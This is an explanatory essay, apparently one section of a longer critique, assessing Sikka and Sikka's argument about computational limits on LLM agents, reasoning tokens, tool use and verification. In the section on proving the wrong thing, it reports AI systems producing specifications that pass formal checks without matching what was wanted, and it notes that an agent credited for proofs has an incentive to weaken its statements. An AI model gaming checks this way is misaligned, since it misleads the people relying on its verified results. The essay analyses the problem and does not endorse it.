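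The theorem supports part of the Sikkas' argument. For any budget a company sets as a function of input length, some problems will be out of reach. But a larger budget brings some of them within reach. Each budget therefore has its own limit, and N²·d is not special among these limits.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild for the field, though no real model meets all of them. The budget must grow at least as fast as the input and in a regular way, so the theorem does not cover a model that always writes short answers however long its input is. Each attention head must divide all its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens. The precision of the model's numbers must increase slowly as the text gets longer, whereas real models have fixed precision and a maximum text length. Like the theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, this one does not identify any practical task that needs the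 larger budget.

### The Sikkas' two replies

The Sikkas' first reply to the objection about reasoning models is that a single reasoning step may be too complex for one bounded operation. But every algorithm breaks down into Turing machine steps that each depend on only a few symbols, so a step that is too complex can be divided into smaller ones. The reply therefore works only against a model that tries to do too much in one step. Trained models sometimes do that, but the theorem was supposed to cover all models.

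Their second reply, that token budgets are too small for many complex tasks, is much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, allows at most 32,768 reasoning tokens. At one step per token, that is enough to process a list of 32 items if the task takes exactly n³ steps for n items. A million tokens would be enough for 100 items. Even at the speed of Percepta's transformer, a program of ten trillion steps would take more than ten years.

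However, one token can replace many steps, since each pass can draw on everything the model has written. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that t tokens can replace at most about t² + n² Turing machine steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A task that needs n³ steps therefore needs at least about n^1.5 tokens, and n³ tokens are always enough. For 1,000 items, that is between about 32,000 and a billion tokens, ignoring constant factors. Some cubic tasks might just fit into a current token budget, and others might exceed it many thousands of times.

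The limit is less in doubt for exponential tasks. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is one of a group of problems called NP-hard. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that no polynomial number of reasoning tokens is enough to solve these problems in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The Sikkas are probably right that no realistic budget would be enough to solve large problems of this kind exactly, though conventional software faces the same difficulty.

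### How many tokens simple tasks need

Running time gives only weak lower bounds on reasoning length, so Tomlinson and colleagues looked at how information moves through a text. In their model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), the text can be cut at any point. To produce the next token, the BAPO can use everything after the cut, but only a short summary and a few individual tokens from before it. The length of the summary and the number of tokens stay the same however long the text becomes.

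They studied three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, whether any two numbers on a list combine with the last one to make a multiple of a given number, and whether a path connects two points in a network. They proved that the number of reasoning tokens each task needs grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. The proof constructs pairs of inputs with different answers that the model cannot distinguish at any step unless it writes enough tokens.

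They then tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on inputs with size settings from 5 to 101. Each size had 250 cases with the answer yes and 250 with the answer no. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as inputs grew. With reasoning at any setting, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for the longest strings and lists, or more than 80 per item on average, but got only about three-quarters of the longer ones-and-zeros questions right.

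This is direct evidence against premise 2, because the same model failed without reasoning tokens and succeeded with them. It also supports a weaker version of the Sikkas' point about budgets. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in exactly 50 or 100 words, accuracy improved but still fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect on the list and network tasks even at the largest size. Any fixed budget will be too small once the inputs are large enough, but tasks like these need only a small one.

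The same experiment showed that a model does not always use a method available to it. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to count the ones step by step in its visible answer, it often declined or went straight to a wrong total, though it could answer the same questions almost perfectly with its internal reasoning on. The BAPO proofs are about the best possible sequence of steps, and a model still has to be trained to follow such a sequence.

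In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found much worse performance on a different set of tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. The levels run from a small fixed memory to an unlimited tape, and the paper's 115 tasks cover every level. One task gives the rules of a machine that checks for palindromes and asks how many steps it takes on "abba", how it ends and how many marks of two kinds it makes. An answer counts as accurate only if every part is right.

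The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, had an average accuracy of 27.8%, and scored 33.3% at the lowest level and 21.7% at the highest. The low score at the lowest level matters more for the Sikkas' argument. A machine at that level reads its input once with a fixed memory, so its work grows linearly with the length of the input, and no version of the complexity ceiling explains the failures there. Scores also didn't fall steadily from level to level. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5.8% at the lowest level and 21.9% on some of the tasks above it.

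More computation helped, but inefficiently. DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised its average only from 12.5% to 13.9%, with a higher score at the lowest level but lower scores at every level above it. When the researchers instead took 32 separate answers and counted a task as solved if any was right, the figure rose to 39.1%. Each doubling of the number of answers added about five percentage points, and they estimated that passing 90% would take more than 10,000 answers per task. A conventional program does each task perfectly in under a millisecond, so it often makes more sense for an agent to run code than to reason. Dong and colleagues conclude that the barrier is inefficiency rather than an absolute limit on capability.

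They also had a language model grade the wrong answers. It generally gave high marks for understanding the terminology and lower ones for applying the rules. A model's grades are weak evidence, but they fit the other results, in which the models mostly knew what to do and made mistakes while doing it.

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi study

The Sikkas' only experimental evidence on reasoning models is a study from Apple, published a month before their paper. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the n − 1 on top of it. Each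 extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of no mistake if 99% of moves are right | Chance if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically none | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | practically none | practically none |

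The Apple team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The reasoning models did well on small puzzles but got almost no answers right at around eight or nine disks. As they approached that size, they began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

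The Sikkas point out that the puzzle takes exponential time, which is true for any machine that has to list the moves. But whatever the cause, the models failed far below the Sikkas' limit, at sizes where exponential growth had hardly begun to matter. For a prompt of only 100 tokens and a d of 3,000, N²·d is 30 million, while eight disks take 255 moves. In a river-crossing puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed when the solution needed only 11 moves.

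*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. The Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river puzzles that had no solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen first argued that the answers were too long for the token limit. The corrected version estimates ten tokens per move, so the answer for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, and the limit cannot explain failures at eight disks. Lawsen then argued that models choose to cut long answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". The same models did very well on 15 disks when he asked for a program that prints the moves, though he ran only a few trials.

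In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, but defended their main result. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before any limit on output length. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later found no truncated answers in its own tests of the puzzle. Lawsen was right about the river puzzles and the largest towers, but the Apple team had the stronger argument about eight disks.

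Small, random mistakes are enough to explain much of the sudden fall in accuracy, as the table shows, because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A model that gets 99.3% of moves right would do about as well if its mistakes were independent, and it would solve only about 3% of puzzles with nine disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on ten disks with shuffled labels, so that models could not rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as it would if small errors accumulated. Independent mistakes cannot explain everything, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

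The pattern persists in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles. Accuracy often dropped by more than half past a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take an abrupt drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of following an algorithm. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the accuracy per move to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, the number of moves needed for n disks. It therefore predicts an abrupt drop even for a model that follows the algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake.

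If slips are the main problem, giving the model less to keep track of should help. *LEAD* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model sees only the current position of the disks and writes one move and the resulting position. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used similarly small steps and completed more than a million moves without a mistake.

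## Agents that use tools and programs

Premise 3 is that an agent has the same computational limit as the LLM inside it. Sikka and Sikka assume that all of an agent's operations stay within N²·d, which is true only if the LLM does all the work. Many agents also run ordinary software, and the LLM's limit doesn't apply to what that software computes.

### The agent loop

A pure LLM has only its prompt, its learned settings and the text it has written so far. To multiply two large numbers, it has to predict the answer token by token. An LLM with tools can instead send the numbers to a calculator or write a program for a computer to run. In a group of models, several LLMs pass text to one another, so one can divide up a job and the others can each do a part. Without tools, the group still does all its computation in forward passes. This makes it much like a single model that reasons for longer,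 except that each member can work with its own, shorter text.

In a tool call, as *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) formally defines it, special markers separate the command and its result from the rest of the model's text. An agent makes such calls in a loop, run by software that engineers call a harness:

1. The model reads the request, a description of its tools and the record of what has happened so far.
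2. It decides whether to answer or to use a tool.
3. If it chooses a tool, it writes the command, which can be a complete program.
4. The harness passes the command to the tool and adds the output, or an error message, to the text.
5. The loop starts again. It ends when the model gives its answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

The first three steps take place in forward passes. In the fourth, a processor can perform trillions of operations while the network does nothing.

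Repeated hashing is a good example. A hash function converts any text into a short code that looks random. The widely used SHA-256 does this in 64 rounds, each depending on the one before, and produces a 64-character code. Hashing a word, then hashing the result, and so on a million times takes a few billion simple operations, far fewer than the 109 billion that Llama performs on a 17-token prompt. But as far as anyone knows, the 64 million rounds have to happen in order, and Llama has only 28 layers. A model that wrote out every intermediate code would need to write 64 million characters.

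A program that computes one million hashes needs about four lines, and a laptop runs it in about a second. If the task grows to ten million hashes, the model writes one more digit and the processor does ten times the work.

The theory of computation supports this distinction. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that many proofs of Turing-completeness for transformers let the model's text window or numerical precision grow with the input. Such proofs describe a series of ever larger models rather than a single one. A real model has a fixed window, so the system's computational power depends largely on what the harness does with text that no longer fits. If the harness replaces older text with a summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory however long it runs. If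 the harness can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whichever transformer it contains. That power comes entirely from Python, so the result doesn't show that a particular model will write useful programs.

Much simpler tools are enough. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that an agent can simulate any Turing machine if it has a memory and basic tools for reading and changing that memory. A single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that memory is also what matters for recurrent models, which carry a fixed amount of information from one token to the next. A tool with a finite number of internal states gives them no new kind of power, but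 an unlimited tape makes them Turing-complete.

### Twenty cities

The Sikkas' main example for agents is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, there are 19! orders for the other 19. This counts each route twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, different routes. A computer that compared a billion routes a second would need nearly two years to compare them all.

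The Sikkas assume a method that uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or other approximations, but they are wrong that it then has to compare every route. Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method in 1962 that needs none of those aids. Suppose a driver has left the depot, visited cities A, B and C, and arrived at D. There are six possible orders for A, B and C, but the best way to finish the trip is the same for all six, so the program keeps only the shortest. It does this for every group of cities, starting with the smallest groups, and for every city that could come last in the group. This takes on the order of 20² · 2²⁰ steps, or about 4 × 10⁸, which the same computer can do in less than half a second.

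This example doesn't clearly exceed the Sikkas' limit of N²·d either. A prompt that lists the 190 distances between 20 cities, with one token for each distance and one for each separator, has 380 tokens. With Llama's d of 3,072, N²·d is about 440 million.

| Cities | Possible routes | Held–Karp steps | Held–Karp time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
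| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 10¹² | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 10⁴⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 20 days |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ | about 130,000 years |

The Held–Karp method still takes exponential time, and each extra city slightly more than doubles the work. A processor a thousand times faster could handle only nine or ten more cities in the same time. No known exact method avoids exponential growth in every case, and a polynomial-time one exists only if P = NP. An agent that can use a computer is therefore not bound by the limit on a forward pass, but it is still bound by the computer's limits.

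Practical solvers do much better than you would expect from the table. They first solve an easier version of the problem, for example one that allows several separate loops instead of a single trip. No real route can be shorter than the answer to this easier version. A solver can work out this minimum for all the routes that use a certain road and, if it is longer than a route already found, discard them all at once. By 2006 researchers had used this approach to find a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that it was the shortest. However, the approach is not guaranteed to be fast, and some much smaller problems can take far longer.

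A delivery company rarely needs that proof. A program can start with any reasonable route, replace two of its roads with two others whenever that makes it shorter, and stop when no such change helps. The result is often within a few per cent of the best route, and comparing its length with the solver's minimum length shows the most it could be off by.

LLMs are poor at this work when they try to do it directly. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that one early method, which had models propose and improve solutions, got worse beyond about 20 variables. It also reports that simple heuristics beat every LLM tested on the travelling salesperson problem. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a study by Duchnowski and colleagues in which a program that took the best-looking option at each step matched or beat most of the LLMs on three NP-hard tasks.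 When GPT-4o used Python and a standard optimisation technique, it beat that program on two of the tasks, including the travelling salesperson problem.

More recent agents can write competitive solvers themselves. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) tested them on job-shop scheduling, another NP-hard problem, in which a factory must choose the order in which its machines process a set of jobs. On three established families of problems, the agents' programs found better schedules than the best published ones. One agent wrote its solver in a single session of 101.6 minutes for $10. After that, each new schedule needed only processor time. A method based on the commercial solver CP Optimizer still did better on one set of problems with transport robots. The agents did best on problems with special structure that general-purpose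 solvers do not exploit.

### Reasoning compared with delegation

Several studies from 2026 measured how much tools help on tasks that need many exact steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, asked 12 models to put up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% with a search program that runs in less than a tenth of a second. Without the program, accuracy fell below half at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. The paper's fitted formula estimates that GPT-4o could manage only two or three swaps if it had to be right 95% of the time.

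Guo and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, partly because training on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. That is weak evidence, since they trained only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the search program solved the whole puzzle exactly, so the gap is about as large as delegation could make it. Even with the program, 6–24% of attempts failed because of mistakes in formatting or copying between the model and the program.

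*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. The models had to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is "on" if four particular inputs are all on, and the formula's output depends on whether the number of terms that are on is odd or even. The model received the terms already known and 32 examples, and had to cancel out the effect of the known terms to find the next one. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

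| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests in the bottom row ended in server errors, but its score would still be 88% if they counted as failures. The task has 255 known terms, about half of which can affect any one example, so it takes around 4,000 small checks. The models therefore failed at a task that is far below any version of the complexity ceiling and that a processor can do almost instantly.

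Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the program itself helped or only running it. After two small Qwen models had solved a step with a program, the researchers turned off code execution for the next step but left the program and its output in the text. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, no better than guessing, even though the models could revise their answers up to three times.

The loop can help even when the LLM does all the calculating. Qiao and colleagues tested this on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one condition, a model tried to solve the whole expression in a single reply. In the other, the model chose the next operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and another tool put it back into the expression. At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions, the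 loop sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra call was another chance to fail. For GLM-4.5-Air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures caused by badly formatted or cut-off replies rose from 11 to 90.

### What the harness costs

Each call to a model costs money, and so does the text the model rereads. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured these costs with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than those in the arithmetic test. They built 100 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem used the answer to an earlier one. They used 30 chains to develop the methods and kept the other 70 for the final test.

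| Method | Correct final answers | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with the full history each time | 67 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem per call, with only the answers it needs and a check | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The most expensive method was not the most accurate. Sending only the necessary answers cut the input by a factor of 11, but still used about two and a half times as much input as a single call. It got only five more chains out of 70 correct than the single call did, so a company might reasonably prefer the single call where mistakes do little harm.

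The gain was much larger on chains of 16 steps of exact arithmetic with very large numbers. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake in about 5% of steps, so without checks only 51 of 100 chains succeeded. When the harness checked every four steps and went back to the last accepted result after a mistake, 99 of 100 succeeded. This used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain on average, compared with 16 for a single attempt at each step. That figure excludes the work of an ordinary program that first combined each group of four steps into one formula for the check.

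### The Sikkas' concessions

Sikka and Sikka accept part of this in their discussion. They write that their work is about individual LLMs and that several working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities". They cite the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, who argued that intelligence can emerge from parts that are not intelligent. Yet their theorem explicitly covers "an LLM-based agent". These statements are compatible only if "agent" means a single LLM that works without outside computation.

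Vishal Sikka told Wired that components built around LLMs can "overcome those limitations", which supports this narrower reading. Some of the paper's references also support it. The paper cites AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a program for exact geometric deduction. It also lists Sikka's own company, Vianai, among efforts to augment or constrain LLMs with more rigorous methods, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in such systems.

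On this reading, premise 3 holds for an agent that is only an LLM and fails for one that can run programs. ServiceNow's reply to the paper, as Briefly summarised it, relies on the same distinction. If ordinary software does most of a procedure, a limit on LLMs has little bearing on that software. But a product that the theorem doesn't cover can still make mistakes.

### What the model still has to get right

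A tool performs the computation that the model requests, which may not be the one the user needs. Suppose a dispatcher asks an agent for the best route for a van. The dispatcher may want the quickest route, have customers who are only at home in the morning, or need the driver back by five. A solver that minimises distance will find the shortest route, which may not meet any of these needs.

The model can also give the solver wrong data. If it copies one distance as 15 kilometres instead of 51, the solver finds the shortest route for the wrong set of distances. The model also has to choose a suitable program. A program that compares every route will work in a test with eight cities but run for years with 20. *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems* (2026) tested this choice by giving each program 300 seconds to finish. In a preliminary experiment, LLMs could not carry out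 complex repeated calculations without code.

In that study, when a program crashed, the researchers passed the error message back to the model so that it could correct the code. A program based on a wrong distance or a misunderstood request still returns a route, without an error message.

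## Whether agents can check each other's work

Premise 4 is that agents cannot check one another's work on tasks past the bound. Sikka and Sikka argue for this by imagining one agent that solves a problem needing at least n³ steps and another that has to validate the solution. They assume that the validating agent can perform only about N²·d steps and that validation would "in general" also take n³ steps, so they conclude that the agent cannot validate the solution accurately. But an agent that reasons at length or runs programs can perform many more than N²·d steps. The assumption about validation is also wrong for many problems, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it.

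The corollary to Theorem 1 is only that there are some tasks whose results LLMs cannot check. One is the earlier question of whether a program will have printed "yes" after ten trillion steps. The answer is just a yes or no, so in general the checker has to run the program itself. (Cryptographers have found ways to produce a short certificate while a program runs, which others can check quickly, but producing it takes far more computation than running the program alone.) Elsewhere, the Sikkas make the broader claim that agents' attempts to verify one another's work "will in general not work", and premise 4 depends on it.

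### Finding and checking

Suppose a customer with 40 unpaid invoices sends a payment without saying what it is for, and a clerk wants to know which invoices add up to that amount. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets of invoices, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 18 minutes to try them all. But if an agent proposes a set, a checker only has to add up the amounts, which takes at most 39 additions, and compare the total with the payment.

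With 60 invoices, the same computer would need more than 36 years to try every set, while checking an answer would take at most 59 additions. A faster method for 40 invoices is to split them into two halves, list the million or so possible sums for each half, and look for a pair of sums that makes up the payment. This takes a laptop about a second, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of invoices.

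Computer scientists put this problem in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether any set of invoices adds up to the payment, and the certificate is a set that does. NP contains easy problems as well as hard ones. If P = NP, every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method for finding the answer. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists think, the hardest problems in NP, including the invoice problem, have no such method, so finding an answer to them is harder than checking one.

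Wayne, the software consultant who compared an LLM's passes to a processor's clock cycles, also made this objection. He wrote that the Sikkas confuse the time it takes to solve a problem with the time it takes to verify a solution, and that a solution can take exponential time to find but polynomial time to verify.

Their own matrix example illustrates the mistake. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices, A and B, takes a million multiplications by the school method. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a proposed answer, C:

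1. Choose a column of 100 random numbers.
2. Multiply B by the column, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by the original column, and compare the two results.

If C is right, the results always match. A wrong answer passes at most one time in a million if the random numbers are whole numbers from one to a million. The check takes 30,000 multiplications, and that number grows with n², so the Sikkas' claim that validation needs at least n³ steps is false even for a task they chose.

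### When checking is hard

The Sikkas also write that verification "is often harder than the task itself". This can be true when a task has many acceptable answers. For example, it is easy to write a program that always finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it finishes. When a task has only one right answer and a dependable method for finding it, checking is no harder than the task, because the checker can follow the same method and compare answers.

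In the travelling salesperson problem, the difficulty of checking depends on the claim. A checker can confirm that a route through 20 cities is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up 20 distances, but to confirm that it is the shortest route, the checker has to rule out all the others. Nobody knows of a short proof that would do this in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The Sikkas are right that this kind of claim can be very hard to check, and their list of similar packing and scheduling problems is reasonable.

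Some routes have a short proof that they are the shortest. Every round trip uses two roads at each city, so its length is at least half the total length of the two shortest roads at every city. If a route is exactly that long, it must be the shortest, and confirming this takes a few hundred steps. Most routes are longer than this minimum, so solvers work out higher ones, and the resulting proof can be enormous.

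Software verification is the Sikkas' other strong case. In model checking, one program works through every state that another program can be in. A system with 50 on-off settings can have more than 10¹⁵ states, and each extra setting doubles the number. It may be easy to show that a system has a fault by running it on an input that makes it crash, but showing that it never crashes requires accounting for every possible input. The Sikkas consider this case especially relevant because so many people use LLMs to write and verify software.

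The Sikka paper is right that trying every possibility becomes impractical in large systems, but a checker doesn't always have to. For example, if a program always confirms that a position is within a list before reading from it, a proof can show that the program will never read past the end, whatever the input, without testing each state separately.

### Kinds of verifier

An agent's work can go to several kinds of verifier, and a pass means something different with each.

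| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Faults on any other input |
| Database rules | The record meets set conditions, such as debits equalling credits | False entries that meet the conditions |
| Formal proof checker | The statement follows from the definitions and assumptions | A statement that differs from what the user wanted |
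| Second LLM | Another model found no fault | Faults it overlooks, including those it would make itself |
| Person | Someone judged the work acceptable | Faults outside that person's knowledge or attention |

Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users can identify the other 10%. He says consistency checks, such as a rule that the money going into a transaction must equal the money coming out, are necessary but not sufficient. The books still balance, for example, if an agent posts a payment to the wrong customer's account.

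People can judge almost any kind of work, but they are slow compared with the systems they are checking. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws. By 22 May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to do the checking. If the unreviewed reports were equally accurate, about 1,900 of them would be false alarms, and someone would have to review the reports to find out which.

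### Hard problems with cheap checks

A formal proof checker avoids much of this bottleneck. The user, or an AI model, writes a statement and its proof in a programming language designed for proofs, such as Lean or Rocq. The checker then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the checker only has to examine the one it is given.

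This makes hallucination much less dangerous. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an LLM writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again. The part of the checker that makes the final decision is small, and experts have examined it closely. As Cook notes, it could still contain a bug, but a false proof would have to exploit that bug to get through.

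The start-up Harmonic built its AI system Aristotle on this principle. Aristotle writes its mathematical arguments in Lean, so a program can check them without relying on the model's judgement. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Harmonic has since extended the approach to C programs and hardware designs.

There were far harder examples in mathematics in autumn 2026. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days, working largely on its own, to write the first complete version that a computer can check, which has 13 million lines of Lean code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

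The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved in November after 167 years as an open problem. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude over about six weeks. He released some 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed that the statement and the proof were correct. Luke Sernau and others later rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines.

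These problems don't have a complexity in the Sikkas' sense, because each is a single question rather than a task whose input can grow. They still show that how hard a piece of work is to produce is a poor guide to how hard it is to check.

Anthropic and its partner company Theorem applied the same method to software, the Sikkas' own example. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software converted the tests into formal statements that the program would not fail on any input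 up to a certain size. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq to prove them. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 places where a test enters a library, for inputs under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents cannot verify software with too many states to list.

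However, the guarantees are narrow. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but not wrong results, so a library that always returned zero could pass. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger result for the Linux kernel's zlib code, showing that it follows the published standard for that compression format.

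### Proving the wrong thing

A check is useful only if it tests the right statement, and even the check in the invoice example falls short of this. If the 40 invoices average £1,000, they come to £40,000, or 4 million pence. The 1.1 trillion sets therefore share about 4 million possible totals, an average of about 275,000 sets per total. Adding up a set can confirm that it matches the payment, but not that the customer meant to pay those invoices. Emailing the customer to ask would be a better check.

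Cook came across a more serious case while working for Amazon's drone programme. Someone had formally verified collision-avoidance software, but the proof assumed that two objects were flying at constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Real aircraft need such software because their velocity and altitude vary.

The risk grows when an LLM writes both the proof and the specification, the formal statement of what a program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

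They also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of etcd, a database, in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

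Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in this area, so they have an interest in stressing how much skill the work takes. But it is hard to dispute their central point that a proof checker cannot determine whether a specification matches what someone wanted, and that an agent that gets credit for a successful proof has a reason to weaken the statement it is proving.

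The problem also came up in mathematics in November 2026. Lean's library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P ≠ NP. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic acknowledged a remaining gap in its paper, because whether its formal statements matched the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers".

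### Work without a formal check

A legal memo has no single statement to prove. Software can confirm that the cited cases exist, the quotations are accurate and the dates are consistent. But whether a precedent applies to a client's situation is a matter of judgement, and two good lawyers may disagree. A strategy paper can be even harder to assess. If it recommends opening an office in Brazil, the company may not know for years whether that was wise, and even then the result could be due to luck.

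The Sikkas' theorem has little bearing on work such as judging a legal argument, because nobody can say how many steps that takes. This work is hard to check because there is no agreed standard, a problem human reviewers face too.

For such work, a company might ask a second LLM to review the first one's output. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 100 memos, ten of which contain a serious error, and the reviewer normally catches 90% of errors. On average, one faulty memo gets through. But if five of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses all five, and five or six faulty memos get through. Shared misunderstandings are more likely when the same model does both jobs.

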